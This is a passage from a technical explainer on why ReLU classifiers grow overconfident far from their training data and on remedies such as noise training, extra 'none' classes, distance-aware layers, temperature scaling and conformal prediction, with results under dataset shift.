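Let $v_k$ be the row of $V$ for class $k$ in that last region. The difference between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

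$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, the first term is positive for every other class and grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the second stays fixed. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_k}$ gives

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-(f_k-f_l)}}$$

Every term in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability of class $k$ tends to 1.

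With two classes and a logit difference of $0.5x$, confidence is 73% at $x=2$, 99.3% at $x=10$ and 99.995% at $x=20$. In a larger network, the logit difference can change slope more often, and confidence may fall along part of the ray, but it approaches 100% after the last change of slope.

The theorem requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows. If two classes shared a row, their logits would differ by the same constant however far the input moved, and if those classes had the largest logits, neither could approach a probability of 1. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. Even if they occurred, the exception would cover only inputs in that region. The phrase "almost every direction" excludes rays along which two classes tie exactly, such as a ray along a decision boundary.

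### Where it applies

Under the theorem, high confidence far from the training data can still be correct. In the two-class example with noise of variance 3, the correct log-odds are exactly $x/2$, so 99.995% is the right confidence at $x=20$ if the classes still follow their bell curves that far out. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cites a proof that ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear relationship correctly if the training data are varied enough. But data from one part of the input space cannot establish whether the same relationship holds elsewhere, and the network's confidence grows whether or not it does.

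*Exactness at Inference* also warns that people often overstate the scope of such results, which concern ReLU networks. The proof does cover convolutional and residual layers, pooling, and the "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero. But Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation prevents the effect by rescaling the values within a layer separately for each input, which keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation does not prevent it, because after training it rescales every input by the same fixed amounts. Units that saturate, as in many continuous-time recurrent networks, also limit how far the logits can grow. Confidence can still be very high when the logits are bounded. If the difference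 between two logits levels off at 10, confidence levels off at 99.995%.

How far an input must be from the training data before the limit matters depends on the problem. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers forecasts of a patient's disease score from a brain scan and a time, which can be arbitrarily large. In experiments on synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting behaviour as little as a few years beyond the patient's observations. The argument about regions still works when only the time grows and the scan stays the same, provided the logits have different slopes in the time direction.

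The theorem does not apply directly to images, because each pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and an image cannot move along a ray forever. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on noise images, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing every value at random, then blurring the results and stretching the contrast. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.949 on test images, of which it classified 91% correctly, and 0.825 on the noise images.

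Confidence fell on noise, but it should have been close to 0.1, because there were ten classes and no evidence for any of them. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the test images would also have accepted 82% of the noise images. The problem was much milder on handwritten digits, where mean confidence on noise was 0.463 and confidence separated noise from digits almost perfectly.

They then followed the theorem's construction, multiplying random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. This always worked. The median factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, 1.5 for the digit network and 28.1 for a network trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled pixel values fell outside the valid range, but clipping them back into it hardly helped. The CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the clipped images.

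With a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the colour values to full brightness, leaving a mostly white image with coloured specks. Such images are within the range a camera could produce, but the theorem gives no prediction for them. The evidence of overconfidence on valid images is therefore experimental and comes from particular networks.

### Why one temperature cannot remove the effect

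Temperature scaling with a fixed temperature $T$ slows the growth of the logit differences but doesn't stop it. With $T=5$, the difference of $0.5x$ becomes $0.1x$, so confidence reaches 99.3% at $x=50$ instead of $x=10$. Confidence at $x=2$ also drops from 73% to 55%, which is too low if 73% was correct. $T$ would have to grow with distance from the training data to hold confidence down everywhere.

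With two classes, a fixed temperature also doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so a far-away input that got higher confidence than a familiar one still does. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails too, because the far-away inputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing low confidence far from the training data requires a different architecture. In the meantime, they propose a change to training that reduces the problem for images.

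### Training for low confidence on noise

Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds noise images to the training set and penalises confidence on them. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary labelled images and half of noise. The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), also searches around each noise image $z$ for the nearby image $u$ on which the network is most confident, and penalises its confidence there. With $N$ labelled images, the ACET loss is

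$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, E_z\!\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le 0.3}\ \max_k\, \log p_k(u)\right]$$

The first term is the usual loss on labelled images. The second is smallest when all classes have equal probability, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search may change each pixel value by up to 0.3. CEDA uses the same loss without the search, so it evaluates the second term at $z$ itself.

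The table gives the mean confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks. "Adversarial noise" is noise altered by a search like the one in ACET, but with 200 steps instead of 40. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but of different kinds of objects.

| Test inputs | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
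| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Both methods removed all unwarranted confidence on noise like that used in training, without reducing accuracy. When a search looked near that noise for inputs that still produced high confidence, only ACET removed all of it. Both methods also reduced confidence on images of house numbers, which neither had used in training, but confidence hardly changed on photographs of unfamiliar objects. These photographs share textures and shapes with the training images, so training a network to have low confidence on noise does little to lower its confidence on them.

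ACET also pushed the effect farther from the training data without eliminating it. The median scaling factor for the CIFAR-10 network rose from 8.1 to 45.3, and only 3.4% of the clipped images produced a confidence above 95%. For digits, the factor rose to $3\times10^{15}$, which makes the limit irrelevant in practice, but for the CIFAR-100 network it stayed at 9.9.

The loss trains the network to predict the true labels of clean images and to give equal probabilities for pure noise. It sets no target confidence for images that are noisy but still have a right answer, such as a grainy photograph of a cat, so the network's confidence in those cases depends on how it happens to interpolate between clean images and pure noise.

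### An extra class with a faster-growing logit

A classifier can have an additional class for "none of these", with a pile of unrelated images as its training examples. An ordinary extra class does not escape the theorem, because its logit grows linearly like all the others and some other class may grow faster along a given ray. Rashid and colleagues designed an extra logit that must eventually win. Their method, PreLoad, takes the values $G(x)$ in the network's last hidden layer and computes

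$$z_{\text{none}}(x) = w\cdot G(x)^2 + b$$

where the square applies to each value separately and every weight in $w$ is positive. The ordinary logits are linear in $G(x)$, so the squared one overtakes them once $G(x)$ is large enough.

For example, suppose the hidden value is $x$, the two ordinary logits are $0.5x$ and 0, and the extra logit is $0.05x^2-5$. At $x=2$ the extra logit is −4.8 and the first class keeps its probability of 73%. At $x=10$ that probability is 98.7%. At $x=20$ the extra logit is 15 and the first class's logit is only 10, so the probability of the first class falls to 0.7%.

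They prove that, for any network with this extra logit, the probability of an ordinary class cannot tend to 1 as the input moves away along a ray. They also prove that, for ReLU networks that meet a condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction. The first result is weak because it still allows an ordinary class's probability to tend to 0.999. The second applies only in the limit and does not give a distance by which the extra class must have the highest probability.

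The team multiplied uniform noise by 10,000 and counted how many of these inputs passed a threshold that accepted 95% of normal test images. More than 99% passed with ordinary networks, and none passed with PreLoad on any of five datasets. On CIFAR-10, all of them passed with Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give equal probabilities on a large set of unrelated images. A network can therefore learn to give low confidence to many real images and still give high confidence to extreme inputs.

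PreLoad's squared logit made less difference on realistic images. On average across six sets of unfamiliar inputs, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network let through 51.1%, PreLoad 6.0%, and a network with an ordinary extra class 5.7%. Both extra-class methods trained on the same 300,000 random images as examples of "none of these", which probably explains most of the improvement. The squared logit adds the guarantee at extreme distances from the training data.

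Adding a "none of these" class could harm calibration under noise, since corrupted images may resemble the examples of that class and so get too little probability for their true class. On a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and other corruptions, a fine-tuned PreLoad network was better calibrated than an ordinary one, though Outlier Exposure did better still.

### Basing confidence on distance

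Some older classifiers avoid the problem by design. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares an input with stored training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and computes each logit as

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$$

Each exponential fades to zero as the input moves away from its training point. Far from all of them, every logit is close to zero and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues work out how far is far enough. If $r$ is the distance to the nearest training point and $A$ the largest total difference $\sum_l|\alpha_{rl}-\alpha_{kl}|$ between the weights of two classes $r$ and $k$, then no two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. All probabilities therefore lie within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ whenever

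$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma=1$, $A=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, a distance of about 2.6 is enough.

Distance between raw inputs is a poor basis for recognising images, because shifting a photograph by a few pixels may change most of its values without changing what it shows. A natural compromise is to extract features with a deep network and measure the distance between those features.

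Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, give a theoretical reason for using distance. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that an input comes from the region covered by the training data, and $p_{\text{in}}$ the prediction learned there. If the true labels outside that region could be anything, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss is

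$$p(y\mid x) = \pi(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(y\mid x) + \frac{1-\pi(x)}{K}$$

A network that is 99% confident among ten classes should therefore report 54.5% when $\pi(x)$ is one half. The equal probabilities come from the worst-case assumption. The rule discards useful evidence when inputs from outside the training data resemble those inside it, as with a photograph of a cat in unusual light.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer of a network with an approximate Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. After training, the variance of a Gaussian process is low near the data and rises to a fixed ceiling far away. Calculating it exactly would take too much computation for large datasets, so SNGP approximates the process with 1,024 cosine functions of the network's features. The frequencies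 and offsets of the cosines are random and fixed. The network learns a weight for each cosine, and a standard approximation gives the uncertainty of those weights. To make a prediction, SNGP averages the softmax over the resulting distribution of logits.

Cosines never exceed 1, so these logits cannot grow without limit. The variance alone barely reduces confidence, because it reaches at most about 1. Averaging over a two-class logit with mean 4 and variance 1 lowers the confidence only from 98% to 97%. In an exact Gaussian process, most of the drop in confidence far from the data comes from the mean logit returning to zero. A finite set of cosines only approximates this.

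Liu and colleagues formally define distance from the training data as the average squared distance to all training inputs. If the data form two tight clusters of equal size at −10 and +10, that average is 100 at the empty midpoint and 200 inside either cluster, so the definition treats the midpoint as closer to the data than the data points themselves. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by using the distance to the nearest training input. The Gaussian process itself also avoids it, because its variance depends mainly on nearby training points.

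### When a strange input has familiar features

A distance-based output layer receives only the network's features, and the network may map very different inputs to the same features. Suppose two classes differ in one measurement and the network learns to ignore a second. An input with a normal first value and a second value far outside the training range then has the same features as a training example. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this "feature collapse" and describes how a Gaussian process output layer then assigns the strange input the same high confidence as the familiar one. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because ignoring irrelevant information helps make a classifier accurate.

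Liu and colleagues counter this with spectral normalisation, which limits how far each matrix of weights can stretch a vector. They apply it to residual networks, whose blocks add a correction $g(x)$ to their input, giving $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If the correction changes by at most $c$ times the distance between two inputs, with $c<1$, then

$$\|h(x)-h(x')\| \ \ge\ \|x-x'\| - \|g(x)-g(x')\| \ \ge\ (1-c)\,\|x-x'\|$$

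Two different inputs therefore have different features. The guarantee weakens with depth because the factors from each block multiply. With $c=0.5$ and ten blocks, the network may shrink distances to a thousandth of their original size or stretch them by a factor of 58.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks. Accuracy and ECE are for corrupted test images. The detection column gives the area under the precision-recall curve for using uncertainty to separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 ones, where 1 is perfect.

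| Network | Accuracy | ECE | Detection | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.153 | 0.835 | 3.9 ms |
| Spectral normalisation only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 0.859 | 5.2 ms |
| Gaussian process only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 0.887 | 5.6 ms |
| SNGP (both) | 74.6% | 0.090 | 0.905 | 6.3 ms |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.9% | 0.087 | 0.888 | 38.1 ms |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, using either spectral normalization or a Gaussian process output layer alone made calibration worse than in the ordinary network. SNGP, which combines them, was almost as well calibrated as an ensemble and took about a sixth of the computing time. The combination was less essential for networks trained on CIFAR-100, where the Gaussian process alone lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.239 to 0.166 and SNGP lowered it to 0.117. SNGP's error was lower on CIFAR-10, but its confidence still differed from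 its accuracy by an average of nine points under corruption.

A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still ranks SNGP among the strongest single-network methods. The main limitation it identifies is that SNGP follows only one of several different solutions training could have found, so it misses uncertainty about which is right. Bayesian treatments of the ReLU theorem, which average over plausible weights, have a similar limitation.

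Researchers have looked for simpler ways to keep features distinct. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against feature collapse to residual connections. This fits the inequality above, where the unchanged $x$ keeps different inputs apart. It also found that training a network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) avoids retraining by measuring uncertainty at an earlier layer, where the features have not yet collapsed. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) optionally appends the raw input to the features. This keeps two inputs at least as far apart in the features as they were originally, but distances between raw images may mean little.

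### What distance can detect

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues tested such methods in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026). They took the inputs of 13 real data tables and generated the answers from known random functions with known noise, so that they could calculate the correct uncertainty at each point. Of 17 methods, a version of SNGP and another method based on Gaussian processes came closest to the correct values. The rank correlation between SNGP's epistemic estimate and the correct value was 0.65, against 0.38 for a Gaussian process on features without spectral normalisation.

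Those two networks also differed in other ways, so the team added spectral normalisation to eight further methods. It raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features. Strong weight decay, a general penalty on large weights, gave at most half of that gain. Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did not benefit, which makes sense because they rely on disagreement between predictions. These tests cover only regression on tabular data, with networks of at most four residual blocks.

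The same team trained the methods on white wines and tested whether their estimates of epistemic uncertainty could pick out red wines. SNGP reached an AUROC of 0.976, but a simple distance computed from the raw measurements, with no neural network, reached 0.982. When the team compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, barely above chance. An ensemble did best, at 0.666.

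This outcome supports the objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that having unusual features is different from belonging to a different population. Only a few features may distinguish the populations, and a model usually cannot learn which ones from familiar examples alone. In the wine test, a classifier trained on both colours reached 0.954 on the distance-matched wines, so the measurements contained enough information to tell them apart. A distance-based layer is well suited to inputs that noise or a faulty sensor has pushed far outside the usual range, but it offers little protection against an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values.

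## Correcting confidence after training, and whether current models still need it

Distance-based output layers require a different architecture. It is simpler to keep the trained network and adjust its confidence afterwards, using labelled examples held out from training. Two widely used methods do this. Temperature scaling changes the probabilities, and conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of possible classes.

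### Temperature scaling

With a positive temperature $T$, the softmax becomes

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even and lowers confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, choose the $T$ that gives the highest log-likelihood on held-out examples. For $n$ examples, where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ on example $i$ and $y_i$ is the true class, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $1/T$ is zero when

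$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

The left side is the total logit of the true classes, and the right side is the expected total if the probabilities were correct. The log-likelihood has a single peak in $1/T$, so the best $T$ is easy to find. Guo and colleagues found it in about ten iterations, taking a fraction of a second.

With two classes, let $m_i$ be the gap between the larger logit and the smaller one, $c_i$ the confidence, and $r_i$ a number that is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The condition then becomes

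$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,(r_i - c_i) = 0$$

Suppose a network always has a logit gap of 4, which means 98% confidence, but is right only 73% of the time. The fitted temperature is 4, because dividing the gap by 4 gives 1, which corresponds to 73% confidence. When the gaps vary, fitting the temperature only makes the errors in confidence cancel on a weighted average, so the network can still be miscalibrated at individual levels of confidence.

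### Overconfidence in the networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class problems. They found that newer, deeper networks were not. On CIFAR-100, an older five-layer network had confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer residual network was more accurate but far too confident. The table shows the ECE of several networks before and after temperature scaling.

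| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| TreeLSTM | Film reviews, two classes | 0.066 | 0.018 |

More flexible corrections did no better. Matrix scaling replaces the single temperature with a full linear transformation of the logits, which has about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes. Fitting it to 5,000 validation images raised the ECE of the 110-layer network to 0.255. A version with a separate factor for each class learned nearly the same factor for every class, which suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the overall scale of the logits.

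Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation and weaker weight decay, though they do not claim that these caused it. They describe a plausible mechanism in which a network that already classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly can keep lowering the training loss by enlarging its logits. During one stretch of training on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood on test images got worse.

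### One temperature for one noise level

Guo and colleagues assume that the validation and test examples come from the same distribution. If they do not, one temperature may not suit both. In the earlier two-class example, a temperature of 4 is exactly right under noise of variance 3 but makes the network underconfident on clean inputs.

Fitting the temperature to an equal mixture of clean and noisy inputs gives a value of about 2.4, which leaves the network underconfident by 13 points on clean inputs and overconfident by 8 points on noisy ones.

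### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most common version, which starts from a trained classifier and $n$ held-out labelled examples. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses, the steps are:

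1. For each held-out example, compute the score $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, one minus the probability that the network gave to the true class.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.
3. For a new input, output every class whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$.

With 500 held-out examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $\hat q$ is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2, so an input with class probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would get a set of two classes.

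The guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(y \in C(x)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

where $C(x)$ is the set for a new input $x$ with true class $y$. The upper bound assumes there are no ties between scores. The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples does not change their joint probability. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 501 positions among all the scores. The set contains the true class when that score is in one of the lowest 451 positions, which has a probability of 451/501, or 90.02%.

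This argument doesn't require a good network. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give valid sets, though the sets would be useless. The method also works for regression. If a network predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, the score can be $|y-\mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$, which gives the interval $\mu(x) \pm \hat q\,\sigma(x)$.

The guarantee is only for marginal coverage. The basic score tends to give too little coverage on hard inputs and too much on easy ones. A variant called adaptive prediction sets reduces this imbalance by adding classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold set on the held-out data.

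### Conformal prediction under new noise

People often call conformal prediction "distribution-free" because it makes no assumption about the shape of the data distribution. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) warns against confusing this with robustness to distribution shift. If the held-out examples are clean and the new input is noisy, they are not exchangeable, and the new input's score tends to rank higher than the proof assumes.

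In the two-class example, the set must include every class with a probability of at least 36% to reach 90% coverage on clean data. Under noise of variance 3, the same rule covers the true class only 74% of the time. The share of sets that contain both classes also falls from 14% to 10%, so the sets get smaller on average and their size does not indicate the lost coverage.

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) adjusts for one type of shift by giving each held-out score a weight proportional to

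$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

This ratio is large for inputs that are more common in use than in the held-out data. The method requires a good estimate of the ratio, which can be learned from unlabelled inputs from both sources. It also requires the probability of each label given the input to stay the same. That may hold when a hospital starts treating more elderly patients, if the network receives each patient's age and the risk at each age has not changed.

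New noise violates the second requirement because it changes how likely each label is at a given reading. In the two-class example, even with the exact ratio and unlimited held-out data, the weighted method's prediction sets would include the true class 71% of the time, slightly less than without the weights. Noisy readings tend to lie farther from zero, where the label would be almost certain if the readings were clean, so the weighting shrinks the sets further.

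Even when its assumptions hold, weighting reduces the effective number of held-out examples and makes coverage more variable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and about 0.99 elsewhere. Any error bound that scales with the largest ratio is then as loose as if the held-out set were about 21 times smaller.

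The most direct solution for both methods is to use held-out examples with the same noise as the inputs the network will receive in use. Without such examples, the result depends on how the network's confidence behaves under distribution shift. Most of the concern about overconfidence is based on older networks, and newer ones may not behave the same way.

### Pretrained image models that are underconfident

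Standard training still tends to produce overconfidence. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer during training, and the language model Llama3-8B during fine-tuning on multiple-choice science questions. In all three, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. The ResNet-50 had its lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 at epoch 60 of 200. After full training, its average ECE was 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and 0.092 on CIFAR-100.

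Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that some pretrained models are underconfident. They compared three older image classifiers (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The developers of the newer models had pretrained them on a larger version of ImageNet before fine-tuning them on the standard one.

On clean ImageNet images, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, fitted on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images, lowered the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt needed the correction more than the older model did, but the correction had to raise its confidence.

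Hekler and colleagues then tested the models on images with 19 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. As severity increased, the older models' ECE rose, while the newer models' ECE fell even though they also became less accurate.

The newer models' ECE can fall under corruption even if their confidence drops too little, because they start out underconfident. Suppose a model is 86% accurate with a mean confidence of 77%, and corruption lowers these to 70% and 68%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, although accuracy fell by 16 points and confidence by only 9. Hekler and colleagues offer the same explanation, that shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy and so offsets the initial underconfidence.

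Correcting the underconfidence on clean images removes this offset. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and more elaborate corrections also raised it. For ConvNeXt, rescaling still improved calibration on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original ImageNet, but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because they fool a ResNet-50.

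The cause of the underconfidence is unknown. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation as candidates but did not test them separately. The amount of pretraining data cannot be the whole explanation, because the older Vision Transformer was also pretrained on the larger ImageNet.

Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, would produce such an effect. It replaces each training label with a mixture of that label and an even split over all classes. With a mixing weight of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target for the true class is about 0.90, so a network that fits its targets perfectly is only about 90% confident even where it is always right. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, label smoothing lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.092 to 0.040 but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, where there was less overconfidence to correct.

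### The contrary result on medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet, Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets of 780 to 109,309 images: breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans. The pattern from ImageNet did not hold on these datasets. The two convolutional networks, the older ResNet as well as the newer ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four.

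Under 15 types of corruption on the skin images, ECE again rose with the error rate, including for ConvNeXt and BEiT. These two architectures had shown the opposite trend on ImageNet, so their design alone cannot explain the ImageNet trend. Hekler and colleagues attribute it to training, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar images. This is plausible, but the fine-tuning procedure and the number of classes also differed between the two experiments.

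Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin images as on ImageNet but less well on the other three medical datasets. Temperature scaling and a close variant were still the most reliable methods there, whereas more flexible methods did better on ImageNet. Smaller datasets leave fewer examples for fitting a correction, which favours simpler methods.

### Shifts between hospitals, scanners and places

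Most studies create dataset shift by corrupting clean images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) instead uses shifts that occur in practice, such as new scanners for mammograms, new staining procedures for tissue samples and new locations for wildlife cameras. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks and compared several corrections, both for models trained from scratch and for models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2.

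The fine-tuned models were consistently better calibrated under distribution shift, and an additional test indicated that this was due to pretraining rather than model size. Correcting their confidence after training still helped.

The choice of correction method mattered less than the data used to fit it. The best results for single models under shift came from adding a small number of unrelated images to the held-out set. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, which made up about 10% of the set, even when the task was to classify X-rays. With these images, ordinary temperature scaling was the most consistent method and did at least as well as one designed for shift. After accounting for the unrelated images, the researchers found no significant differences between the correction methods.

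The improvement often made calibration worse on unshifted images. This is probably because textures belong to none of the classes, so including them favours a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on every input. That helps when shift has made a model overconfident but leaves it underconfident otherwise.

They also tested a method that sets a separate temperature for each image according to how far its features lie from familiar ones. This could in principle avoid the trade-off. It helped considerably on mammograms, but made little difference on several other datasets and sometimes made calibration worse on tissue samples.

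An alternative to correcting confidence after training is to train with both label smoothing and a penalty on low-entropy predictions. Among uncorrected models trained from scratch, this combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of those it halved the ECE of standard training. Neither technique was as consistent on its own, and correcting the models after training removed the combination's advantage.

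### When accuracy collapses

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images. Eight were pretrained on such images, seven were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and one used random features as a baseline. The team kept each network's weights fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur.

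On clean images, the networks needed little correction. Accuracy averaged 0.847 for the geospatial networks and 0.839 for the general-purpose ones, with ECEs of 0.034 and 0.038. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy across all 16 networks fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and almost every network became overconfident. Temperature scaling did not lower ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the geospatial networks and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general-purpose ones.

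Temperature scaling had almost no effect because ECE on the clean images was already small, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1. Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

Rejecting uncertain cases did not work well either. As cloud and noise increased, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions eventually stopped improving accuracy, because many errors had high confidence.

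Lehmann and colleagues examined the networks' features for a cause. Under corruption, the geospatial networks' features changed less than those of the general-purpose networks. If the features barely change, the classifier has little basis for lowering its confidence. Even when the features changed a lot, the geospatial networks made more confident errors: 14% of their predictions were wrong and highly confident despite large changes in the features, compared with 6% for the general-purpose networks. But the evidence is a correlation among 15 networks, and one geospatial network, Panopticon, had stable features but the smallest share of confident errors. The groups also differed in architecture and in the distortions used during pretraining, which often include blur when the images are ordinary photographs.

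A similar collapse occurred in models that generate text. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, which have about two billion weights each and answer questions about images. The test used 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers, and degraded the photographs in six ways, including compression, blur, glare and low light.

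Such models offer two measures of confidence. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Internal confidence is the average probability the model assigns to each token, or piece of text, in its answer. Qwen2-VL's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. SmolVLM rarely gave a number.

In most conditions, Qwen2-VL's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones far better than its stated confidence did. On clean images, the AUROC was 0.92 for internal confidence and 0.49 for stated confidence, but these figures depend on a single error because the model was right on about 99% of roughly 100 images. Under the strongest glare, where about 13 answers were wrong, the values were 0.91 and 0.69, with overlapping confidence intervals. SmolVLM's internal confidence was less informative, and in several conditions chance could explain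 the result.

On the darkest images, Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from guessing. Its stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its internal confidence by 0.06. Internal confidence also no longer reliably identified errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 for Qwen2-VL and 0.54 for SmolVLM. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before images reach the model, rather than relying on a confidence threshold afterwards.

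Temperature scaling made the network more overconfident on the darkest images. The temperature fitted on clean images was 0.5, which raises confidence. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but increased it on the darkest images from 0.650 to 0.756. Both changes are consistent with the effect of halving the temperature. It raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.99, which is right for clean images, but it also raises 0.87 to 0.98 on the darkest images, where accuracy is only 0.22.

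### Why the results differ

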